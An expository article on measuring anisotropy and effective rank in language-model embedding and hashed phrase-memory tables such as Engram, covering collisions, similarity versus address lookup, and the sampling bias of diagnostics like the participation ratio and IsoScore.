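# Anisotropy and low effective rank in embedding and memory tables: how they are measured and what they mean for lookups

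## What is stored in a lookup table, and what does a lookup have to tell apart?

Language models and search systems keep much of their information in tables of vectors. A vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred or a few thousand long. A table is a matrix whose rows are vectors, and a lookup fetches one or more of the rows. Some systems fetch a row by its number, while others compare a query vector with the stored vectors and fetch the most similar ones. Researchers who measure these tables often find that the rows point in similar directions (a form of anisotropy), or that they differ from one another along only a few directions (low effective rank). Either property could make rows harder to tell apart, but how much that matters depends on what the lookup uses the vectors for.

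### From token tables to phrase tables

Every large language model has at least one such table, at its input. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each distinct token has a number that gives its row in the token embedding table. The models that Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained for *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* had a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens and rows of 2,560 numbers, so this table held about 331 million values. Training sets those values along with the rest of the model's weights. When the model looks up a token, the token's row becomes the first version of its hidden state, the vector that each layer updates in turn.

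A token table has one row per token, whatever the surrounding text. A lookup for "Wales" returns the same row in "a weekend in Wales" and in "Diana, Princess of Wales", so later layers have to distinguish the two uses. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier interpretability research in which this takes six layers. At the token "Wales", the first two layers of a model encode roughly a country in the United Kingdom, the fourth and fifth a royal title, and only the sixth the particular princess. Because the meaning of such a phrase hardly varies, the model could in principle look it up and use those layers for harder computation.

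Conditional memory, which follows from that idea, is a large table inside the model with rows for short phrases as well as single tokens. The best-known design is Engram, from DeepSeek and Peking University. The conference version by Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calls the same module Deep Sparse Embedding, but later work has kept the name Engram. DeepSeek has since built it into a production-scale model with 196 billion parameters in the memory and 552 billion in the rest of the model, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

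Much of what these rows hold seems to be factual knowledge. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set all 768 million rows of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to zero. Accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and works, fell 36.8 points from 52.4, and the answers stayed fluent but became factually wrong. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test on their 27-billion-parameter model, which kept only 29–44% of its score on factual benchmarks but 81–93% on reading comprehension. Both tests probably overstate what the table alone can supply, because a model trained with a memory never learned to work without one.

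### One Engram lookup

If we treat each word of "Alexander the Great" as one token, then when the model processes "Great", Engram forms the phrases "the Great" and "Alexander the Great" from the latest tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also uses phrases of four tokens. Before forming phrases, Engram merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitals or a leading space, so "Apple" and "apple" count as one. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, this reduces the number of distinct token IDs from 129,280 to 99,092.

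A hash function then computes a row number from each phrase. The same tokens always give the same number, and different tokens give numbers that look unrelated. Engram applies several hash functions to each phrase, and each function has its own table. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has eight tables per phrase length, with about 16 million rows in each, so in each of the two layers that contain a memory module, it fetches 24 rows for each position in the text. Each row is 256 numbers long. Engram joins the 24 rows end to end into a memory vector *e* of 6,144 numbers.

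The pair "the Great" retrieves the same rows whatever the wider text, whether the sentence is about Alexander or *The Great Gatsby*. Two learned matrices then project *e* to the width of the hidden state, giving a key, *k* = *W*<sub>K</sub>*e*, and a value, *v* = *W*<sub>V</sub>*e*. The value is the content that the memory could contribute. The key is compared with the current hidden state *h*, which carries the context, to determine how much of that content enters the model.

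The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so (10, 3) has length √109, about 10.4. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, which is 110 for (10, 3) and (11, 0). The cosine is the inner product divided by both lengths, here 0.96. It depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

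The gate, a number between 0 and 1, is

$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where *d* is the number of coordinates in the hidden state and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. RMSNorm rescales a vector so that its coordinates have a root-mean-square of 1, which makes its length √*d*. Leaving aside the learned scales that such normalisation layers usually carry, the formula therefore reduces to σ(√*d* × cosine of *h* and *k*). With *d* = 2,560 the multiplier is about 51, so the gate is sensitive to small angles: a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, a cosine of 0 gives 0.5, and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes a signed square root before applying σ, which would bring the 0.93 down to 0.83.

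Finally, the model adds α*v* to the hidden state. The original Engram also passes the gated values through a short convolution, which mixes in values from nearby positions. DeepSeek dropped this step from the larger model because the gain did not justify the extra complexity.

The gate lets the same stored row have very different effects in different contexts. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", Chen and colleagues measured a gate of 0.035 at "The" and gates of 0.20 to 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". They also followed the row that one hash function returns for "a good". Its gate strength (the sum of squares over the model's four parallel hidden-state branches) was more than fifty times as high in a passage about the key to a good holiday as in one containing "there is a good and clear reason".

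Gates can also close completely during training. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes this happening in two models trained with a hashed phrase memory. The developers released both models without the memory, and the larger one scored very slightly better without it.

### Collisions

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion pairs, as Lin (2026) points out in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, and far more triples, so no table has a row for each. In a table with 16 million rows, about a thousand possible pairs share each row on average, though most of those pairs never occur in real text. When two phrases that do occur share a row, which is called a collision, training has to fit one vector to both. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*,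 describe such a row as superimposing the meanings of several phrases.

Engram uses several hash functions to tell apart phrases that collide in one table. It takes this approach from *Hash Embeddings for Efficient Word Representations* (Svenstrup, Hansen and Winther, 2017), which built each word's vector out of several hashed ones. Two phrases that collide in one table will almost certainly land on different rows in the other seven, so the joined vector *e* is different for practically every phrase, even though it shares each of its pieces with other phrases.

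The hash function and table size also affect how often different token pairs share a row. Liu and colleagues compute a pair's row by multiplying the previous token's number by the vocabulary size, adding the current token's number, and taking the remainder after division by the table size. They found that collisions rise sharply when the table size is near a whole multiple of the vocabulary size. If the table is exactly 30 times the vocabulary, for example, the row depends on the previous token only through its remainder after division by 30, so for any given current token, over 4,000 different previous tokens lead to the same row. Choosing a prime table size close to a multiple does not help, and they advise staying well away from multiples.

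It is less clear how much collisions hurt a model. Lin gave the 100,000 most frequent pairs and the 100,000 most frequent triples their own rows in a small model, holding the total number of parameters fixed. The validation loss was 4.4799, compared with 4.4809 with ordinary hashing, and this difference is well within the variation between training runs (0.008 to 0.012). The model had only 185 million parameters, not counting its memory, and was trained on 82 million tokens, so the result is little evidence about tables at DeepSeek's scale. *Think Twice* lists collision noise in its discussion of the abandoned memory, whose tables had only about 1.7 million rows each for a training run of 805 billion tokens. Its developers plan a much bigger table for the next version.

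Exact matching avoids the problem for the phrases it covers. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of the million most frequent phrases of each length from two to four tokens. It fetches the row of the longest phrase that matches, and uses hashing when none does. Its rows are hidden states from another model, computed in advance.

### Fetching by similarity

In both Engram and exact matching, the tokens alone determine which rows are fetched. This is called address lookup. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) notes that retrieval in the general scheme does not require scanning or computing over the table. The system can therefore work out the row numbers early and fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the chip is busy with earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters this way and lost at most 2.8% of throughput. If someone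 overwrote the whole table with random numbers, every phrase would still fetch the same rows, though their contents would be useless.

Similarity search, by contrast, uses the stored vectors to choose what to return. In document retrieval, the system stores one vector per document or passage, computes another from the user's query, scores each stored vector against the query vector by cosine or inner product, and returns the highest-scoring documents.

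A language model can also search a table internally. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) built a memory layer with learned keys and values. A small network turns the hidden state into a query. The layer finds the *k* keys with the highest inner product with the query, converts their scores into weights and returns the weighted sum of the matching values. Comparing the query with every key would be slow, so the layer builds each key by joining two half-length keys from two short lists. A full key's score is the sum of its halves' scores, so the best *k* full keys contain only halves that rank in the top *k* of their own list, and the layer needs to search only the two lists. For about a million keys, this finds the exact top *k* with roughly a thousandth of the work. On news text, a 12-layer model with one such memory reached a perplexity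 (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 15.6, against 16.0 for a 24-layer model without one. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) later used the same product keys in larger models.

"Key" means different things in the two designs. In the memory of Lample and colleagues, the keys determine which values the layer fetches, whereas Engram computes its key from rows it has already fetched, and the key affects only the gate. Lample and colleagues therefore had reason to care how their keys and queries were distributed. They noted that randomly initialised keys fill the space fairly evenly and that normalising the queries helped to spread them over more of the keys. They also tracked how evenly the test queries used the memory, since a layer that gave nearly all its weight to the same key for every query could do the same job with a single value.

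### What it means for rows to bunch together

Four rows with two coordinates each are enough to show what the measurements are about.

| Row | Vector | Length | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 3) | 10.4 | (0, 3) |
| B | (10, −3) | 10.4 | (0, −3) |
| C | (11, 0) | 11 | (1, 0) |
| D | (9, 0) | 9 | (−1, 0) |

The mean of the rows, taken coordinate by coordinate, is (10, 0). All four vectors point in nearly the same direction as the mean. Even A and B, the pair furthest apart in angle, have a cosine of 0.83. The rows form a narrow cone, which is one form of anisotropy, and a reader who saw only the cosines would conclude that the rows are nearly the same. After centring, which subtracts the mean from every row, A and B point in opposite directions and C is at right angles to both.

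The variance of the rows is their average squared distance from their mean, which here is 5. Of that, 4.5 lies along the vertical axis and 0.5 along the horizontal. The direction of greatest variance is called the first principal component. In this example it is the vertical axis, which accounts for 90% of the total. The rows could spread in two directions but spread mostly along one, so their effective rank is low (the next section gives the exact formulas). Centring removes the cone, which comes from the position of the mean, but leaves the effective rank unchanged, because that depends on how the rows spread around the mean. In real tables, which have hundreds of coordinates, a cone and a low effective rank can each occur without the other.

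### Two ways to tell rows apart

Discriminability is how well a lookup's result separates one context from another, and it needs a different definition for each kind of lookup.

In similarity search, the right row has to rank first. Suppose a system searches the four rows by cosine with the query (10, 2). Row A ranks first with 0.996, and C and D tie at 0.981. If slight noise moves the query to (10, 1.4), C and D rank above A, by 0.990 to 0.988. No query can separate C from D by cosine, since they point in the same direction. The margins are thin because the large shared first coordinate dominates every score.

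For address lookup, discriminability means that the model can use different rows differently. A phrase that hashes to row C gets (11, 0) and a phrase that hashes to row D gets (9, 0), and the lookup won't mix them up however similar the rows are. But if all the rows in a table were identical, each lookup would return the correct row and still give the model no information about which phrase had occurred. Real tables fall somewhere between identical rows and well-separated ones. The matrices that produce the key and the value can also enlarge the small differences between rows and shrink what the rows have in common, a step that a plain cosine search lacks.

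Average cosine and effective rank are computed from the stored vectors alone, so they don't depend on how a system fetches those vectors. When vectors are bunched in similar directions, a search can return the wrong row. It is an open question whether the same bunching does comparable harm to a table that the model reads by address.

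## How is the shape of a set of stored vectors measured?

Most diagnostics are based either on how far the rows spread along different directions or on the angles between pairs of rows. Two diagnostics can support opposite conclusions about the same table. Readers therefore need to know the formula used for a published figure, the number of rows included, and whether the researchers subtracted the mean row first.

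### Counting directions

Take a table with *N* rows and *d* coordinates, and write *x*<sub>i</sub> for row *i* and *μ* for the mean row. The covariance matrix is

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the principal components, and each eigenvalue *λ*<sub>k</sub> is the variance of the rows along one of them. Dividing the eigenvalues by their total gives shares *p*<sub>k</sub> that add up to 1. The four rows from the previous section, (10, 3), (10, −3), (11, 0) and (9, 0), have eigenvalues 4.5 and 0.5, so their shares are 0.9 and 0.1.

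The first-principal-component share is the largest of these, *p*<sub>1</sub>. It doesn't measure how the remaining variance is spread over the other directions, so very different tables can have the same share. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is 10% in a table with 1,000 coordinates, the rows might vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the rest, or one direction might hold 10% of the variance while the other 90% is spread evenly over the remaining 999.

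Effective rank uses all the shares. Del Giudice (2020) describes measures of this kind as finding the equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance. Two formulas are common:

$$\text{entropy effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big)\qquad\qquad \text{participation ratio}=\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

If the variance is equal along *k* directions and zero along the others, both formulas give exactly *k*. For the four rows, the entropy version gives 1.38 and the participation ratio gives 1.22. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) notes that the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy version, because each is the exponential of an entropy and the participation ratio's entropy is never larger than the other.

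For the table with one direction at 10% and an even tail, the entropy effective rank is 693, while the participation ratio is only 92. The participation ratio squares each direction's share of the variance, so weak directions barely affect it, but the entropy still counts them if there are enough of them. If the first principal component's share is *s*, the participation ratio must lie between 1/*s* and 1/*s*², here between 10 and 100. As a rough guide, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, cite an earlier neuroscience result that when the participation ratio is *k*, the top *k* components typically explain 70–80% of the variance.

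Effective rank also depends on which matrix it is computed from. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) defines the entropy version for any matrix, with *p*<sub>k</sub> as the *k*-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. If the matrix is the covariance matrix, its singular values are the variances, which gives the formula above. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) uses this convention. If the matrix is the centred table itself, its singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so the shares are more even. For the four centred rows, the shares become 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank rises from 1.38 to 1.75. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) uses this unsquared version on tables of image embeddings, without centring.

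Roy and Vetterli's interpretation seems to support using variances to count the directions that rows use. They consider random vectors whose variances along the principal directions are the *σ*<sub>k</sub> in the formula, and show that the effective rank is the average number of significant dimensions in such a vector. For stored rows, the variances are the *λ*<sub>k</sub>. Either convention is usable, but numbers from one are not comparable with numbers from the other.

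Neither effective rank nor the participation ratio measures whether the directions hold anything useful. A table of random numbers scores close to the maximum on both. Garrido and colleagues found that, among image models trained by the same method, those with higher effective rank tended to classify images better. They also found that high rank was necessary but not sufficient for good results, and they advise against comparing ranks across methods.

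IsoScore turns the same information into a number between 0 and 1. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, rotate the data onto its principal components, list the variances, rescale that list to a fixed length and measure how far it lies from a list of equal values. The steps look elaborate, but the algebra reduces to

$$\text{IsoScore}=\frac{\text{participation ratio}-1}{d-1}$$

so IsoScore adds no information beyond the participation ratio and the number of coordinates. The four rows score 0.22. Because the score is a fraction of the available dimensions, rows that spread evenly over 50 directions score 0.05 in a table with 1,000 coordinates and 0.01 in one with 4,096. Someone who wants to know how many directions the rows use should convert it back.

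### Angles, lengths and single coordinates

The mean pairwise cosine is the average cosine between two different rows. Researchers usually estimate it from a random sample of pairs, but there is an exact shortcut. Scale every row to length 1 and let *m* be the mean of the scaled rows. Then

$$\text{mean cosine}=\frac{N\lVert m\rVert^2-1}{N-1}$$

The shortcut shows that the mean cosine depends only on the length of the average of the normalized rows. A high value means the rows lie in a narrow cone, but the mean cosine doesn't measure how they spread around the cone's axis.

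Rudman and colleagues tested this with artificial data. In ten dimensions with equal variance, moving the mean away from the origin pushed the cosines towards 1, although the spread of the points did not change. In two dimensions with the mean at the origin, the average cosine stayed near 0 whether the variances were equal or one was 75 times the other. They conclude that mean cosine does not measure isotropy, which follows from their definition of isotropy as equal variance in every direction. But the position of the mean also affects a system that ranks rows by cosine, so mean cosine still measures something relevant to such a system.

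They also found much lower mean cosines in language models than earlier studies had. They suggest sampling noise as the likely reason, since they drew 250,000 pairs and some earlier studies drew as few as 1,000. But an average over 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03, which seems too small to explain a large gap. Differences in which tokens the studies sampled could change the average much more.

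The nearest-neighbour cosine looks at the closest pair instead of the typical one:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\neq i}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

The mean cosine similarity between each row and its nearest neighbour is the diagnostic most closely related to similarity search, because when a lookup returns the wrong row, it is most likely to be the nearest neighbour of the right one. But because it's an average, a table where a tenth of the rows are exact duplicates can have the same value as one where all the rows are slightly too close. It is also high whenever the rows use few directions, even if none are near-duplicates. For example, it is about 0.44 among 1,024 random rows spread evenly over 50 directions.

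Norm spread is the standard deviation of the row lengths divided by their mean. It is 0.07 for the four rows, and for rows of independent Gaussian numbers it is about 1/√(2*d*), or 0.016 with 2,048 coordinates. Norm spread doesn't depend on the rows' directions, but a large spread can distort the diagnostics that do, since a long row adds to the covariance in proportion to its squared length. If 2,047 rows of length 1 spread evenly and one more row has length 100, the first principal component accounts for 83% of the variance because of that one row. Scaling all rows to length 1 before computing the covariance removes the effect, and is the natural choice when the system compares rows by cosine.

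The largest-coordinate share is the variance of the most variable coordinate as a fraction of the total variance. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, calls it rogue-dimension dominance and found it the best predictor, among several, of how much worse cosine did than other ways of comparing embeddings. Unlike every other measure here, it depends on the choice of axes. The four rows have a largest-coordinate share of 90% because their main direction runs along the second coordinate. Rotating the whole table by 45 degrees would give the two coordinates equal variance and reduce the share to 50%, but the lengths, cosines and eigenvalues would stay the same.

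The largest-coordinate share can never exceed the first-principal-component share, so a high value shows that one direction dominates. A low value doesn't rule this out, because the dominant direction may be spread across many coordinates. Whether the axes matter depends on how the vectors are used. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change their cosines or inner products, but it can change rank-based comparisons and the results of compressing each coordinate separately.

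Rudman and colleagues rotated a two-dimensional cloud of points whose variance splits 90 to 10, like that of the four rows, and got an IsoScore of 0.216 in all four orientations. The partition score, an older isotropy measure that compares how strongly the rows line up with different directions, ranged from 0.445 to 0.673 in its usual approximate form.

### Two tables with different faults

Two artificial tables show how much the diagnostics can differ. Both have many rows and 1,000 coordinates, and each row is the sum of two vectors. One vector has length 1 and its own random direction. The other has length 3 and lies along a line that all rows share. In table A, this longer vector is identical in every row. In table B, a coin flip for each row decides its direction along the line, so it has mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 along that line. Every row in both tables has a length of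 about √10.

In table A, the inner product of two rows is about 3 × 3 = 9, because the rows' own parts are nearly at right angles to each other and to the shared vector. Dividing by the squared length of 10 gives a cosine of 0.90. Without centring, the average squared value is 9.001 along the shared direction and 0.001 along each of the other 999. The shared direction then has 0.9001 of the total and each of the others has 0.0001, which gives an entropy effective rank of 2.8. Subtracting the mean removes the 9 and leaves 0.001 in every direction, so the effective rank rises to 1,000.

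In table B, two rows have a cosine of about 0.9 if their coin flips agree and −0.9 if they don't, and the average cosine is 0. The mean row is zero, so subtracting it leaves the variance along the shared line at 9.001 and the effective rank at 2.8.

| Diagnostic | Table A as stored | Table A after centring | Table B, stored or centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour cosine, 1,024 rows | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
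| Entropy effective rank | 2.8 | 1,000 | 2.8 |
| Participation ratio | 1.2 | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| Share of the strongest direction | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Norm spread | 1% | 0 | 1% |

Table A's vectors lie in a narrow cone, which subtracting the mean removes. Table B's variance is concentrated in one direction, and subtracting the mean doesn't change that. The mean cosine misses the problem in table B, while the centred effective rank and IsoScore both miss the one in table A. IsoScore gives table A a perfect 1 because it centres the data. The effective rank without centring is 2.8 for both tables, which shows that each has a problem but doesn't distinguish between them.

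The unsquared effective rank would be misleading for table A as stored. It is 737 out of a possible 1,000, although 90% of the vectors' squared length lies along one line.

Some recent papers report a separate score for each fault. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) measures angular uniformity by mean cosine and variance uniformity by IsoScore. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) defines a similar pair. Its first score is 1 minus the ratio of the mean row's length to the mean length of the rows, and its second is the logarithm of the centred entropy effective rank divided by the logarithm of *d*. Table A scores 0.05 on the first and 1 on the second, while table B scores 1 and 0.15.

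The largest-coordinate share depends on the direction of the shared line in table B. If the line runs along one coordinate, that coordinate holds 90% of the variance. If it runs diagonally across all 1,000 coordinates, each holds 0.1%, as in the centred table A.

### Too few rows

These figures assume far more rows than coordinates. In practice, the sample is often small, which lowers the measured effective rank even when nothing is wrong with the table.

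The reason is easiest to see from the angles. For centred rows of equal length, the participation ratio equals 1 divided by the average squared cosine over all *N*² pairs, including each row paired with itself. In an evenly spread table, two different rows have an average squared cosine of 1/*d*. A row paired with itself has a squared cosine of 1, and a fraction 1/*N* of the pairs are of that kind. Adding the two contributions gives

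$$\frac{1}{\text{participation ratio}}\approx\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{d}$$

With 2,048 rows and 2,048 coordinates, perfectly even data therefore gives 1,024, half the true value. Sha and Zhao derive the same result, in the form *Nd*/(*N* + *d*), from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a large random matrix.

That law describes how much the measured variances differ when the true variances are all equal. In *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026), a histogram of singular values from 100 random matrices, with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns each, follows the predicted curve closely. The values run from about 0.3 to 1.7 times what infinitely many rows would give. When *N* equals *d*, the measured variances run from almost zero to four times the true variance. Sampling lowers the entropy effective rank less than the participation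 ratio. For *N* at least as large as *d*, the law gives an entropy effective rank of about *d* × exp(−*d*/2*N*), or 1,242 for 2,048 rows and 2,048 coordinates. Computing it from unsquared singular values would give about 1,650.

| Rows sampled from even data, *d* = 2,048 | Participation ratio | Entropy effective rank | IsoScore | First-principal-component share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,242 | 0.50 | 0.20% |
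| 20,480 | 1,862 | 1,948 | 0.91 | 0.08% |
| 204,800 | 2,028 | 2,038 | 0.99 | 0.06% |
| No limit | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1 | 0.05% |

Rudman and colleagues recommend a sample orders of magnitude larger than the dimension, which is consistent with the table. Li and colleagues used 100,000 vectors to compute their IsoScores, and Garrido and colleagues found that 25,600 vectors were enough for a stable estimate with 2,048 coordinates.

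Chun and colleagues extend the formula to data that is not evenly spread. The measured participation ratio satisfies approximately

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}}\approx\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\text{true}}$$

where *P* is the number of sampled rows and *Q* the number of sampled columns. The term 1/*Q* is for brain recordings, which capture only some of the neurons. Someone who measures a table has all its coordinates, so it drops out. With 2,048 rows, a measured value of 10 corresponds to a true value of 10.05, a measured 300 to about 350, and a measured 1,000 to about 1,950. A small sample is therefore perfectly good at detecting a table that has collapsed onto a few directions. It is poor at telling a moderately spread table from a very well spread one, since a large range of true values gets squeezed into a narrow range of measured ones.

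The bias in the participation ratio can be corrected without more data. It comes from products in which the same row appears twice, so Chun and colleagues average only over products of distinct rows. They tested this corrected estimator on hidden states from a Llama 3 model with 4,096 coordinates, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. As they used fewer sentences, the ordinary estimate fell steadily while the corrected one barely changed. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate still showed roughly how dimensionality rises and falls across the layers, but it was far too low and obscured finer differences between layers.

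The entropy version has no equally simple correction. *The Geometry of Saturation* derives a bias that is inversely proportional to the number of samples, but its size also depends on all the eigenvalues, not only on the effective rank. Two tables with the same true effective rank can therefore give different estimates from samples of the same size.

Noise has the opposite effect, making a table look more evenly spread than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) considers rows that are averages of a token's hidden state over a limited number of contexts. Each average has an error about equally large in every direction, which adds about the same small amount to every eigenvalue. If each row of table B picks up random noise of length 1, as large as the row's distinct part, the participation ratio rises only from 1.2 to 1.5, but the entropy effective rank doubles from 2.8 to 5.6 because it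 gives more weight to the many weak directions.

The noise also varies between models. Across the training runs in *Through the Looking Glass*, the variance that causes it differed by a factor of 700 and tended to be larger in better models, so the bias is worst for the models researchers most want to compare. Researchers can correct for this by splitting the contexts into two halves and taking the participation ratio of the covariance between the halves, because independent errors cancel there. A trained table may have a similar problem if many of its rows still hold mostly their random starting values.

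The nearest-neighbour cosine rises with the number of rows, because each row has more candidates. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions is roughly Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*d*. With 1,024 random rows and 2,048 coordinates, a row's nearest neighbour is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a baseline cosine of 0.07. The common shortcut √(2 ln *N*/*d*), where *N* is the number of rows, gives a slight overestimate of 0.08. The baseline is 0.09 with 10,000 rows and 0.11 with three million.

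In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng and colleagues measured grafted tables of three million rows by sampling 10,000 rows for norm spread, 2,048 for effective rank and first-principal-component share, and 1,024 for the nearest-neighbour cosine. Ten thousand rows are plenty for estimating norm spread. With 2,048 rows, the effective rank has the ceiling described above, which is about 1,024 or 1,242 for a donor with 2,048 coordinates, depending on the formula.

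A sample of 1,024 rows is more of a problem for measuring nearest neighbours. Suppose every row in a table of three million had one exact duplicate. A random sample of 1,024 rows would have only about a 16% chance of containing a matching pair, so its nearest-neighbour cosines would usually not show the duplication. The sample would still reveal a table in which nearly all rows are close together, because almost any two sampled rows would then be close. A better way to find near-duplicates is to compare the sampled rows with the whole table. For 2,048 sampled rows and three million candidates, this takes about six billion cosines, which is quick on modern hardware.

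### Rows that the system reads often

An average over rows gives every row equal weight, but a system reads some rows far more often than others. Yokoi and colleagues note that "the" makes up about 5.9% of the words in large English collections and "isotropy" about 0.0000035%. When they drew 50 words uniformly from a vocabulary, the sample included "scintillation", "rubato" and "hexahedron". When they drew by frequency instead, they got "the" several times, along with "of", "were" and "station". The ordinary mean of a word table weights words uniformly, so it is an average over nearly all rare words.

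Frequency weighting replaces 1/*N* with the probability *w*<sub>i</sub> that a lookup reads row *i*, both in the mean and in the covariance:

$$\mu_w=\sum_i w_i x_i\qquad\qquad C_w=\sum_i w_i(x_i-\mu_w)(x_i-\mu_w)^\top$$

The effect can be large because, as Yokoi and colleagues note, word vectors tend to cluster by frequency. Take a table with 1,000 coordinates in which every row is a random vector of length 1, and suppose that one row in a hundred, those for the commonest phrases, also contains the same extra vector of length 3. If these rows serve half of all lookups, the two ways of counting give very different pictures:

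| Diagnostic | Each row counted once | Rows weighted by reads |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.0001 | 0.23 |
| First-principal-component share | 8% | 69% |
| Entropy effective rank | 750 | 15 |

Both columns describe the table correctly, and the choice between them depends on the type of lookup. In similarity search, every stored vector is a candidate for every query, even if it is rarely retrieved, so counting each row once describes the candidates a query is compared with. In address lookup, rows that are never read have no effect, so weighting rows by how often they are read describes what the model receives.

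Yokoi and colleagues tested weighting on STS-B, a sentence-similarity benchmark, with word vectors as the only input. Subtracting the unweighted mean from the GloVe word vectors lowered the score slightly, from 46.2 to 45.2, while subtracting the weighted mean raised it to 52.3. Their weighted diagnostics also tracked task scores across a range of word tables much better than the plain mean cosine. Words appear in sentences in proportion to their frequency, and in this respect the task is more like address lookup than document search.

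Weighting also complicates comparisons between tables and hidden states. Hidden states collected from running text include one vector for each occurrence of "the", so a plain average over them is weighted by frequency. A token table or a grafted table holds each entry only once, so part of any difference between its unweighted figures and those for hidden states may come from the weighting.

### A random table of the same shape

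The simplest way to avoid most of these traps is to run the same code on a random table with the same number of rows and coordinates, and report both results. For example, a participation ratio of 900 for a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 coordinates is 88% of what perfectly even data would give, even though it is less than half the number of coordinates.

Sha and Zhao do this for AI benchmarks, measuring how many distinct abilities each one tests from a table of which models passed which tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, has a participation ratio of 7.9 across 134 models, against 105.7 for a random table of the same shape. MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, has a ratio of only 2.4, but its score table has just three rows, and random data of that shape would give 2.95. SWE-bench Verified therefore varies along more directions, but its ratio is only 7.5% of the random value,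 compared with 81% for MuSR.

Comparing the data with randomly shuffled data also shows which principal components are more than noise. BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, had a participation ratio of 29, but only eight or nine of its components were stronger than in the shuffled data.

The random table should match the real one in everything except the property being measured. If the real rows differ in length, the random rows should have the same lengths, because a few long rows lower the participation ratio whatever their directions. If the real measurement weights rows by reads, the random one should use the same weights. For centred rows of equal length, the 1/*N* in the sampling formula then becomes the sum of the squared weights. The word "the" has a weight of 0.059, so it alone adds 0.0035 to that sum, which caps the participation ratio at about 288 however many coordinates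 the table has. A weighted participation ratio of 150 from a table with 2,048 coordinates might therefore be close to the best possible.

A third kind of reference, made by shuffling the values within each column separately, helps locate a fault. Shuffling keeps the variance of each coordinate but destroys the correlations between coordinates. If the shared line in table B runs along a single coordinate, that coordinate still holds 90% of the variance after shuffling and the effective rank stays at 2.8, so the fault is one outsized coordinate. If the line runs diagonally across all 1,000 coordinates, the effective rank rises to about 1,000, so the fault is in how the coordinates vary together.

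## Why do a language model's hidden states often point the same way?

Most published measurements of this kind describe hidden states. Researchers have known since 2019 that the hidden states of many language models lie in a narrow cone, but they still disagree about why. The cause matters for memory tables because a grafted table stores hidden states directly, and a model's own tables are trained together with its layers.

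### From word vectors to hidden states

The first finding concerned word vectors, which come from older tables that store one fixed vector per word. Mu and Viswanath reported in 2018 that these vectors share a large mean and a few dominant principal components. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts that these shared directions mostly encode a word's frequency rather than its meaning.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured three models whose word vectors depend on the surrounding text. BERT and GPT-2 are early transformers with 12 layers each, while ELMo is older and uses recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. Ethayarajh fed all three the same sentences, kept the words that appeared in at least five contexts, and estimated the average cosine similarity in each layer from 1,000 randomly sampled word vectors.

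In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also tended to have narrower cones in higher layers, though BERT's cone was narrower in its second-to-last layer than in its last. The only layer without a cone was ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its letters without using the context.

A model can still tell words apart when their vectors have a cosine near 1. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 differ by a vector 14% as long as either of them, and the next matrix can enlarge that difference, as the key and value matrices can in Engram. In GPT-2, a word's vector depended most on its context in the last layer, where two uses of the same word were hardly more alike than two random words.

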